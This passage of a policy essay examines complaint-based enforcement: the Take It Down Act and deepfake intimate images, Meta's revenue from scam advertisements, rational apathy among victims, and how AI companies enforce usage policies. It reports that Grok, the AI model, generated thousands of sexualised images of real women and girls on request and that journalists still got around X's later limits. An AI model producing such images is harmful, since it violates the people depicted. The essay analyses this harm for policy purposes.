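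The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". This is a real change from copyright practice. In a preliminary test, Li's team reported one copy of a picture on X and found that a duplicate stayed up, even when the same account had posted both. Under the FTC's guidance, victims do not need to report duplicates. It is still unclear how hard a platform has to look for them, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick.

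Platforms that break the rule face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Even a small chance of enforcement should be enough to make a large platform comply. If the FTC imposed the full penalty for one in every hundred ignored requests, ignoring a request would cost $531 on average, far more than deleting a picture. The penalty is a much weaker deterrent for a site with an anonymous owner in another country.

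The Act does not let the victim sue a platform that ignores her. She has to complain a second time, to the FTC, which may or may not act. The 48 hours run from her request, not from when the image was posted. If someone posts an image on Friday evening and she finds and reports it on Monday morning, the platform can lawfully leave it up until Wednesday morning, four and a half days after it was posted. Research that Li's team cites suggests that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours.

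### Enforcement since May 2026

On 19 May 2026, the day the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to remind 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline. Most seem to have been ready. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, checked 16 platforms between 12 and 19 May and found a way to report content on all except Apple's. Some reporting forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's seemed to work only for people with an account. X now has an option for reporting content under the Act, and repeating the 2024 audit through that option would be the simplest test of whether the law has changed what X does.

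On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude. It did not publicly name them, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports. According to the FTC's template letter (2026), staff had identified potential violations, including having no process for people to request the removal of images. The letter was not a formal finding, and it did not treat making the images as a breach of the removal rule. A nudify service could apparently satisfy that rule by adding a request form and carrying on as before. It would still risk action under other laws, and a footnote in the letter cites the FTC's 2018 lawsuit against a company for disclosing people's intimate images without consent.

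FTC staff could spot these potential breaches without a victim's help because anyone can check whether a site has a removal form. But normally only the platform and the person who requested removal know whether the platform removed an image within 48 hours, so the FTC depends on complaints to find that breach. In September it published an alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In October it announced a December event to explain the Act to librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

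By early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have taken any platform to court under the Act. The nearest case came in October, when a federal court temporarily halted the activities of a firm that sold help to victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The FTC (2026) accused the firm of misleading customers into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, not of failing to remove images.

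Federal investigations often take longer than six and a half months, so it is too early to conclude that the FTC will not use its new power. If it does, enforcement may be uneven. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that she expected platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, to face few consequences even if they did not comply.

### People who never send a request

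A victim cannot ask a platform to remove an image she does not know about, and Indicator notes that many deepfakes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages that victims cannot see. A classmate who sees one can use the ordinary report button, but he cannot trigger the 48-hour deadline without the victim's authorisation, which she can give only if she knows about the image.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from the "Adult Requests" board on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates. Threads on 4chan soon disappear, so a woman whose coworker posted her photograph there would probably have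 to be reading that board in the same few days to find out.

The same paper examined whether the prospect of the Act reduced the supply of deepfakes. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro then followed the deepfake sections of three other sites until the end of September. For comparison, they built a synthetic control for each site, a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections chosen to match the deepfake section's activity before the vote.

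Compared with the synthetic control, posting rose on all three sites, by about 737 posts a week in one site's deepfake section, about 103 in another's section for AI-generated images, and about 3,300 on the 4chan board. The paper concludes that users moved elsewhere instead of stopping. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

This is good evidence that neither the vote nor the closure suppressed deepfakes, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. AI image tools improved and spread during 2025, and the comparison sections held mostly other kinds of pornography, so growing interest in AI images would produce the same pattern. On the first site, the rise began in March, before the vote. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days just before the vote. The data show that the prospect of the Act did not deter users, but they end nearly eight months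 before platforms had to remove anything, so they cannot show how well the removal duty works.

Some users do keep track of the law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the forums where people make these images, quotes a 4chan user who told others in August 2025 that AI pornography of celebrities was still technically legal in Britain. He was wrong about sharing it, which had been a crime in England and Wales since early 2024, but the criminal penalty would not deter people who made the same mistake.

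### New images of the same person

A removal request covers one image and its identical copies. If someone makes another picture from the same photograph, the victim has to find that one too and send a new request.

Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, let users post "bounties", which are paid requests for a model or an image. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 asked for depictions of real people, and 289 of those targeted women. About 60% of all bounties asked for a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches an image model to reproduce something it wasn't trained to make, such as a particular person's face. Once a user has a LoRA of a woman, he can generate as many new pictures of her as he likes, and none of them will be a copy of one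 she has reported.

Civitai's own safeguard was a notice on bounty pages that involved a real person. It stated that only non-sexual images were allowed and gave the person or her lawyer a way to request the bounty's removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the deepfake bounties that were safe for work but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58.3%), a sample so small that a few pages more or fewer would change the figure a lot. The larger weakness is that the notice helps only if the woman visits a page she has no reason to know about. Civitai prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024 and tightened its rules site-wide in May 2025, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such bounties there when they wrote the paper.

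### False requests and over-removal

Critics of the Act worry more about images being wrongly removed. Someone who sends a false request risks very little, because the Act has no penalty for lying and no counter-notice process. A platform that leaves the image up risks a fine of $53,088. If it removes the image in good faith, the Act protects it from liability, even if the image was lawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to "err on the side of removing" after a valid notice unless the content is clearly lawful.

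Pfefferkorn calls the result "shoot first, ask questions never". She fears that people will use removal requests to target trans people, sex workers whose images are consensual, and political speech. The legal scholar Jess Miers goes further, calling the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*. Evidence from copyright gives these concerns some support, since Urban and her co-authors found many mistaken takedown notices even though senders who lie can be sued.

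Copyright may be a poor guide, though, because these requests are easier to check. A moderator can see whether a picture shows nudity or a sexual act, so he can refuse a request against a news article or a clothed politician in seconds, whereas deciding whether a film clip is fair use takes a lawyer. Sexual images are harder to judge when consent is in doubt, because the moderator can't tell from the picture whether the subject agreed. The best argument for a short deadline is that a wrong refusal leaves a victim's image spreading while the platform investigates, whereas a wrong removal may cost a performer income.

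Congress could have protected uploaders without lengthening the deadline. A counter-notice copied from section 512 would be dangerous, since an abusive former partner could swear that his victim had consented and have the image restored unless she sued him. But platforms could keep a disputed image hidden while a person reviews it. A penalty for knowingly false requests would not delay honest ones, though it might frighten some victims out of filing. Li, whose audit is the best evidence that legal pressure works, also expects fast removal to cause some collateral damage. That damage will be hard for outsiders to measure because the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse.

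### Matching copies automatically

A platform can catch copies of an image it has already removed without waiting for another request. For every new upload, its software computes a hash, a short string of numbers that acts as a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of banned images. Changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, but a perceptual hash gives similar strings to pictures that look alike, so it can recognise a copy that someone has resized or compressed.

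Platforms have long used this method against sexual images of children, often checking each upload before anyone else can see it. For adults, StopNCII lets people create a hash of an intimate image on their own device and share only the hash with participating companies, so a woman who fears that a former partner will post a picture can act before he does. The FTC's guidance suggests, but does not require, that platforms use hashing and share their hashes with StopNCII or, for children, with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

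Hash matching moves most of the work of detection from victims to platforms, much as Content ID did for film studios. But someone has to identify the first image, and a heavily edited copy can get past a perceptual hash. Under the Act, platforms may not have to catch even lightly edited copies, because a cropped picture is arguably not "identical" to the original. The small sites that Li's team found in so many notices are also the least likely to use hash matching. A newly generated deepfake has a new hash, so the system can't detect it until someone reports it.

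### Grok and bans on the tools

In December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures as public replies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images in the thousands. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million in 11 days. At that rate, Grok would have made about 545,000 more in the 48 hours the Act gives a platform to remove one.

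The removal duty was not yet in force that January, and it would have missed many of these pictures anyway, because Grok often put people in bikinis or underwear, while the Act's definition of an intimate image covers nudity and sexual acts. The most effective step came in mid-January, after regulators in several countries had begun to act, when X restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. Journalists still found ways around the limits, but the change affected every user at once, and no victim had to ask for it. It came more than two weeks after the images began to spread, and an earlier legal duty on the toolmaker might have shortened the delay.

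Minnesota has tried to create such a duty with a law that prohibits "nudification" technology. In July 2026, xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks people should shun the tools and has no sympathy for Musk, but he agrees with xAI. He thinks the legislature drafted the law so broadly that it clearly violates the First Amendment.

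Such a ban is hard to draft. Services that advertise undressing are easy to define, but a law limited to them would not have covered Grok, which is a general model. A law covering any software capable of producing these images could include ordinary photo editors, and it could also stop adults from making pictures of themselves. A middle option is to require the makers of general tools to take reasonable precautions, though courts or regulators would then have to decide what is reasonable. The European Union, which is not bound by the First Amendment, amended its AI Act in 2026 to prohibit AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

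A large advantage of bans over removal rules is that an inspector can check compliance without a victim. Li's team showed that researchers can invent a woman, generate her picture and see what a platform does with it. An inspector could upload a similar picture to an image tool and ask for a nude version. If the tool produces one, the inspector has evidence of a breach on the first attempt, even if no one has complained.

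A ban can still push users towards other suppliers. Ding and colleagues list 11 kinds of technology that support these images, from training datasets to payment processors, and describe current policy as whack-a-mole, in which one app disappears and another replaces it. *It Takes a Forum* likewise finds that action by a single platform can work but is not enough unless other providers act too. The hardest source to ban is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine. If a student uses one on his laptop to make a fake nude image of a classmate and shows it to friends on his phone, there is no service for a regulator to inspect and no post for a platform to remove.

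## Scam advertisements and losses spread over many people

A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself has a strong reason to complain, but a man who pays $40 for a jacket that never arrives may decide that complaining isn't worth an evening. If the same advertisement takes $40 each from 100,000 people, together they lose $4 million. Harm that is large in total but small for each victim is called diffuse harm.

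Scammers find many of their victims through paid advertisements on social media, and some now use AI to fake the face and voice of someone people trust. In July 2023 a video on Facebook appeared to show Martin Lewis, a British journalist known for advice on saving money, recommending an investment he had nothing to do with.

### What Meta's documents showed

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the article and its sequels, which won a prize. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods, including medical products. Advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion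 of these every day, so it earned roughly a tenth of a cent each time.

Before each advertising auction, Meta's software estimated how likely the advertiser was to be a fraudster. Meta banned advertisers only if the software was at least 95% certain. Below that level, likely fraudsters had to pay more than other advertisers to win the same space. Suppose the software rates 100 advertisers at 90% and its ratings are accurate. Banning them would stop 90 fraudsters and shut out ten honest businesses, but under Meta's policy all 100 could keep advertising at a higher price. Meta had already done much of the work of detecting fraud, and it chose to tolerate many of the remaining scams.

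In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Meta said it hoped to dismiss no more than 75% of valid reports in future. The rate for reports about advertisements may have been different.

The documents also compared the penalties Meta expected, up to $1 billion, with the $3.5 billion it earned every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. By these figures, Becker's condition for deterrence, *p* × *F* > *G*, fails even if a penalty is certain. Meta's real gain was smaller than this revenue, because it could have sold most of the same space to other advertisers. But according to one document from early 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would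 cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, which suggests that managers thought the gain was still considerable.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective picture. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. He said the 0.15% was a projection, not a hard limit, and denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to. He also said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams or, if Meta ignored most reports, because users had given up reporting them.

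A second Reuters article, in December 2025, gave better evidence of what a company can do when it looks for fraud itself. Meta estimated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and readmitted new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Because Meta changed several things at once, the rise can't be attributed to the team's closure alone.

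According to the documents, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was already investigating Meta over advertisements for financial scams. After the first article appeared, two US senators asked the SEC and the FTC to take vigorous action. Consumer Reports (2025) wrote to the FTC and state attorneys general within about a week, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December. A class action filed in April 2026 also cites the documents, according to *Social Media Scams Cost Americans 2.1 Billion in 2025*, a post by Warrant, which sells marketing-compliance software. The senators' request, the letters and the lawsuits all followed from documents that someone showed to reporters, after users had spent years reporting scams to Meta.

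### Rational apathy

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. Each member is in the position of the underpaid cook, and in a large group his own help makes almost no difference. Later writers call the result rational apathy. For a cheated customer who thinks only of his own money, it comes down to a condition like hers. Write *L* for his loss, *q* for the chance that complaining gets it back and *C* for what complaining costs him in time and trouble. He complains if

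*q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose complaining takes time worth $50. The man who lost $40 on a jacket has no financial reason to complain, even if he is certain to get his money back. If someone lost $2,000 but the money has gone abroad and the chance of recovering it is 1%, a complaint is worth only $20 to her. Rational apathy can therefore extend to large losses.

Most people don't report online scams because they think it unlikely that anyone will act, according to Consumer Reports' *Scams and Platforms* (2026). Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in a year, while the Consumer Federation of America, another advocacy group, estimates the true annual figure at $119 billion. If that is right, victims reported about one dollar in seven of their losses. The ratio is rough, because nobody can observe unreported losses directly.

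Victims may also lack the knowledge or the legal right to complain. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) report that they had seen no consumer cases about AI in Indian courts, and suggest that low consumer awareness and weak technical capacity in enforcement agencies may explain this. India's consumer law also doesn't cover free services, so it may exclude people harmed by a free chatbot.

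But many people complain even when they have little to gain. Meta's users sent in 100,000 valid reports a week, though few can have expected to get any money from doing so. Some were probably angry, and others wanted to protect the next person. User apathy can't explain why 96% of those reports failed.

Olson also saw that a group does better if one member has enough at stake to act alone. In scam advertising, that can be the person whose face the scammers use. Martin Lewis sued Facebook in 2018 over fake advertisements that used his name and picture. He settled in 2019, when Facebook agreed to give £3 million to an anti-scam project run by the charity Citizens Advice and to add a tool for reporting scam advertisements in Britain. His lawsuit helped people who would never have sued over their own losses. But the new tool still relied on users to find the scams, and the deepfake of Lewis appeared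 on Facebook four years later.

### A thousand victims

It is tempting to conclude that diffuse harms always escape rules that depend on complaints. But the number of victims can also help. Suppose an advertisement cheats 1,000 people and each has only a 0.001 chance of complaining, whatever the others do. The chance that a given victim stays silent is 0.999, so the chance that all of them do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one complaint is

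1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The table shows how this changes with the number of victims, and what happens if the authority waits for ten complaints before it acts.

| Victims | Average number of complaints | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | almost zero |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 54% |

Suppose 99.9% of victims never complain. If an authority acts on a single complaint, a scam with 10,000 victims is almost certain to come to light. If it waits for ten, it will almost certainly not act against a scam with 1,000 victims. Authorities often have sensible reasons to wait for several complaints, such as scarce staff or a suspicion that the first one is malicious. But a scammer can stay below the threshold by closing each fake shop after a few hundred sales and opening another.

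In October 2024 hackers took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam to her friends. She reported it at once and asked others to do the same. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports, but it took more than a month to take the account down. By then a former colleague had lost C$40,000, and at least four others had also lost money. If each of 100 reports had an independent 4% chance of success, the 2023 rate, the chance that at least one would succeed was 98%. The long delay suggests that the chances were not independent. Software that rejects one report about an account will probably reject the next for the same reason.

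Victims' chances of noticing a harm can be linked in the same way. The 63% assumes that each victim's small chance of complaining is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that the scheme becomes visible at all, in which case everyone complains. Each victim still has a 0.1% chance of complaining, but the chance of any complaint is now also 0.1%, however many victims there are. Buyers whose jackets never arrive fit the first case, because each can notice the fraud on his own. Job applicants scored by an unannounced tool are closer to the second.

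One complaint also does more to stop a harm than to repair it. A platform that removes an advertisement protects everyone who would have seen it later, but the removal does not refund the $40 lost by each of the 999 people who did not complain.

### Harm to nobody in particular

Some harms have no victim who could complain, however alert people are. Each fake video of a politician or a bank manager gives people a little more reason to doubt genuine recordings. One result is that someone caught on tape can plausibly claim the tape is fake, which the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". A juror who wrongly doubts a real recording hasn't lost money and can't say which fake made her doubtful. The people who saw that fake may have recognised it as fake and lost nothing.

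Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, distinguishes three kinds of harm in "Beyond the individual" (2021). Individual harm affects one person's interests, and collective harm affects the interests of many people in a group, such as the buyers cheated by one fake shop. Societal harm affects an interest that belongs to society as a whole, such as democracy or the rule of law, and is more than the sum of individual losses. Smuha argues that Europe's rules on AI relied too much on individuals who could show they had been harmed, and so left societal harm without an adequate remedy.

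Smuha proposes measures for AI similar to those in environmental law. If a factory poisons a river, perhaps no fisherman or landowner will have lost enough to sue. Environmental law therefore requires impact assessments, open to public comment, before some projects begin, and has public bodies monitor pollution and publish the results. Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, members of the public can also ask authorities for environmental information, take part in decisions and challenge them in court. Environmental organisations can bring such challenges without a loss of their own.

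The comparison is strongest for monitoring, which can find harms without waiting for complaints. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach, using a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model flagged 575,000 posts as being about harms from AI and sorted them into 12 categories, including worries that companies' own complaint records may miss. In a manual check, 70% of the flagged posts were really about AI harms. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and more American than the public, so the method is better at giving early warning of a harm than at measuring how common it is.

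Two advantages of environmental law are hard to copy when the harm is lost trust in recordings. An inspector can measure the mercury in a river and compare it with a legal limit, but trust has no agreed unit and no legal limit. Inspectors can often trace mercury to a factory, whereas thousands of people contribute to the general doubt about recordings, and many of them break no rule. *Between Niti and Nyaya* suggests asking of any rule who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain and who has authority to correct the problem. Lost trust affects everyone, but the other three questions usually have no answer. A right to complain on society's behalf would answer only one of them. It might work better against a specific practice that damages trust, such as selling voice clones without checking for consent, than against the loss of trust itself.

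### Complaining together

When each loss is too small to pursue alone, a person or organisation can pursue many of them together. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems. In these disputes, people usually complained for themselves when the harm was tangible and they could be identified as its victims. Public-interest groups also acted for whole populations when a harm was diffuse or hard to attribute. The researchers chose well-documented disputes, so these cases can show how groups act but not how often no group takes up a diffuse harm.

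Collective lawsuits are one way to handle losses spread over many people. Under an EU directive that has applied since June 2023, approved consumer organisations can sue a trader on behalf of everyone affected. They can get an order stopping a practice without proving that any particular consumer lost money. Refunds are harder, because each country decides whether consumers must opt in to the case or are included unless they opt out. If people must opt in, rational apathy is a problem again, since someone who wouldn't complain about $40 may not fill in a form to recover it either. The rates at which website owners changed their AI settings suggest how much this default could matter.

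Britain's super-complaints go to a regulator instead of a court. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a government-designated consumer body, such as Citizens Advice or Which?, can complain that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The competition authority must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. It can decide to do nothing, but it must publicly explain why, which it need not do for an individual customer's complaint. A super-complaint can also describe a pattern, so the regulator doesn't have to find it across separate complaints.

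In September 2016 Which? used a parallel power to send a super-complaint to the Payment Systems Regulator about fraudsters who persuaded people to make bank transfers. Banks often refused refunds because the customers had authorised the payments. The regulator replied within three months, agreed that banks could do more and declined to make them liable straight away. Banks adopted a voluntary refund code in 2019, but refunds became compulsory only in October 2024, eight years after the super-complaint.

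### Who bears the loss

Under the 2024 rules, the victim's bank must refund most victims up to £85,000 and can recover half from the bank that received the money. A victim now has one obvious place to complain and a good chance of success, so *q* in the condition above is much higher. Each bank bears thousands of losses, which gives it the large stake that Olson thought could get a group to act. The receiving bank has a new reason to check who opens its accounts. Banks object that customers who expect a refund will be less careful, and the rules let them refuse a refund to a customer who was grossly negligent.

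The rules do least for people with small losses. A bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim, so someone who sent £40 to a fake shop may get nothing back. The scheme does not cover payments abroad or in cryptocurrency. The platform that carried the advertisement pays nothing, although Reuters reports that a British regulator linked Meta's products to 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023.

In November 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to go further. A bank that had refunded a customer could recover the money from an online platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The rule still depends on someone reporting the advertisement, but banks are better placed to do this than individual customers because they handle many cases and can trace several losses to the same advertiser.

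A stricter rule would make the platform pay victims' losses whether or not anyone had reported the advertisement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advertiser pays the platform $10,000 and would take $50,000 from victims if it is a fraud. If the software rates the advertiser 60% likely to be a fraud, the platform's expected bill is $30,000, so it will refuse the business. At present it would accept, because 60% is below the 95% threshold. But under the stricter rule the platform would also refuse an advertiser rated at 25%, because the expected bill of $12,500 still exceeds the $10,000 fee. Three in four such advertisers are honest, and many would be new or small businesses with little history for the software to judge. Like the 48-hour rule for intimate images, strict liability would catch more violations by penalizing the platform for missing them, but people with less power would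 bear the harm when it wrongly refuses or removes something.

### The FTC's 2026 consultation

The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since 2024, prohibits scammers from posing as a government body or a business. Newsroom America reports that by late October 2026 the agency had taken down 19 websites that impersonated the FTC and won more than $80 million for consumers. That is much less than the $2.1 billion Americans reported losing to social media scams in 2025 alone, according to Warrant, although only some of those scams involved impersonation.

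On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering whether to extend the rule to platforms. The agency is interested in how platforms optimise advertisements, including by choosing the people most likely to respond. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes its view that platforms profit from this "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". According to Meta's documents, users who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, so optimisation can hurt the same people repeatedly. The focus on optimisation may help the FTC get past Section 230, since the agency could argue that choosing an audience is the platform's own conduct.

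*Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them*, a post by Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that supports the change, shows how easy some checks would be. When the group's staff searched Google for "passport application" in November 2026, the top advertisement was for Gov+, a private company. It appeared above the State Department's own advertisement and lacked the "Not a government website" label that Google puts on some similar services. The staff needed only one search to find this, and no customer had to complain first.

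The FTC has not published a specific proposal, so it is unclear whether platforms would have to look for impersonators or only respond to reports. In 2024 the FTC asked about a narrower test, under which a company, such as one that offers AI image tools, would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that scammers were using its services. A platform that had rated an advertiser 90% likely to be a fraud would find it hard to deny that it had reason to know. The test could also give platforms a reason to stop making such estimates, unless the rule required them to check advertisers.

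A rule for platforms is probably years away. The FTC issued its first notice about impersonation in December 2021 and took more than two years to reach a final rule. At the same pace, a platform rule would arrive around the end of 2028.

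## Usage policies and licences of AI companies

The FTC may need years to decide whether platforms must look for scammers. AI companies already prohibit scams and many other uses of their models in their usage policies. These are private rules, so each company decides how hard to look for violations and how to respond to them.

### Whom a usage policy binds

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, prohibit fraud, threats, weapons development and non-consensual intimate content. They also prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions about employment, housing, credit and other sensitive matters without human review.

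Suppose the employer who rejected the New York applicant used a scoring product built on an OpenAI model, and nobody checked the scores. That breaks OpenAI's policy, but the policy belongs to a contract between OpenAI and its customers, so the applicant normally can't sue over the breach. She can only report it, and to do that she would have to know that software scored her, who sold it, whose model it ran on and that no human looked at the result. Vendors don't always name the model, and they can switch to another without telling anyone outside the company. The woman in a deepfake has a similar problem, because the picture rarely shows which model made it. Complaints from the people harmed can therefore start few cases.

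Even an outsider who learned all this might not know whether the use was a breach. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions to some of its restrictions for selected partners. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that adjust the restrictions for certain government customers. The company and its customer may be the only ones who know what they agreed, just as only NBC knew which of its clips it had supplied to YouTube.

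Outsiders also cannot freely test for breaches. Li's team invented victims to find out how X handled reports about sexual images. OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who ran a similar test on ChatGPT without permission could lose access.

### Models that the company runs itself

A company that hosts a model on its own servers handles every prompt and answer, so it can look for breaches without waiting for a complaint. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a mixture of automatic detection, user reports and human review. The automatic detection includes classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories such as "probably fraud". According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude that each check conversations in real time for a particular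 kind of harm.

Until October 2022, OpenAI, too, required developers to get its approval before launching a product built on its models. In November 2022 it stopped asking them to register their applications at all and said it would monitor use instead.

A company that hosts an AI model can see signs of misuse that the public can't. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts. The first group posed as ordinary Americans angry about electricity prices and data centres. Its operators also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which set out their aims and plans for Facebook. Anyone who saw one of the posts on X would have seen only a short complaint about an electricity bill. Most of the posts drew little or no response.

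AI companies differ in how much they disclose about enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million that its January edition lists for the previous six months. These totals don't measure harmful use, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as signing up from a country it doesn't serve (*Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*). Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason or say how many began with an outside report. The increase could come from more misuse, more users, better classifiers or a campaign against accounts from unsupported countries.

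Child sexual abuse material is the exception. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports about it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the same six months. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them and a classifier that looks for new images produced 2,018, so automatic checks account for at least 97% of the reports. This is probably the easiest kind of breach to detect, since a known image has a fingerprint and nobody has an innocent reason to upload it. Fraud is harder to detect because a fraudster's request for a sales email looks much like anyone else's.

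OpenAI sent the same organisation 126,597 reports over the same period, according to its *Trust & transparency*, but it publishes case studies instead of a total for banned accounts. Between February 2024 and October 2025 these covered more than 40 networks of accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The study of the two Chinese groups does not give the number of accounts or explain how OpenAI first noticed them. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and this one included a network that was spreading false claims about OpenAI. Google's threat-intelligence group likewise publishes selected cases of hackers using its Gemini models.

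The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to report what they did after a notice separately from what they did on their own initiative. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* defines own-initiative action as action taken without a prior order or notice. But these reports cover only users in the EU, and Anthropic's covers only the Claude.ai features that fall within the Act.

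### Models inside other companies' products

Most people who use a model inside another product have no account with its developer. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the version of Anthropic's policy in force since 12 November 2026 also covers people who use Claude through a cloud provider or another firm's software. Many of them have presumably never read the policy.

In this arrangement, nobody outside the customer's office knows everything about how the model is used. If a vendor's CV-scoring product sends each application to OpenAI and gets back a score, OpenAI can see the CVs and the scores but not whether a recruiter reads the CVs before rejecting anyone. The vendor knows which employers bought the product and perhaps how they configured it. Only the employer, which is breaking the rule, knows that nobody checks the scores.

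A developer's checks can also be narrower when other companies build on or host its model. Anthropic says it checks images uploaded to its own products against known child abuse material, so a firm that builds on Claude may have to run its own check. When a cloud company runs the model on its servers, the developer may depend on the information that company chooses to pass on.

Penalties are also harder to target. Suppose a vendor has 500 employers as customers and one of them breaks the policy. If OpenAI cuts off the vendor, 499 innocent employers lose the product. If it asks the vendor to act, enforcement depends on a firm that would lose a paying customer. OpenAI now requires businesses to get its approval before reselling direct access to its models, but the rule does not cover applications that only use a model to power a feature, as the CV scorer does.

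### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can forbid some uses in its licence, but cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had a type of licence that restricts how people may use them, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences.

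Two image generators from 2022 show how little usage terms can do alone. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a hosted service, with filters on prompts and images and a system for suspending users. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August for anyone to download, with a licence, a user agreement and a filter against sexual images. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on any scale for sexual deepfakes of particular individuals, while versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making them. They call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. The models also differed in their training data, since OpenAI had filtered out sexual images and Stability AI's data contained many. Kamachee and colleagues therefore want developers to filter training data and the sites that distribute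 models to look for ones built to make such images, steps that come before a model reaches a private machine.

Licence terms also tend to disappear as people build on one another's work. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then searched code on GitHub, where programmers share software, for the names of 9,112 popular models, and kept only the projects whose code ran a model rather than just mentioning it. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models.

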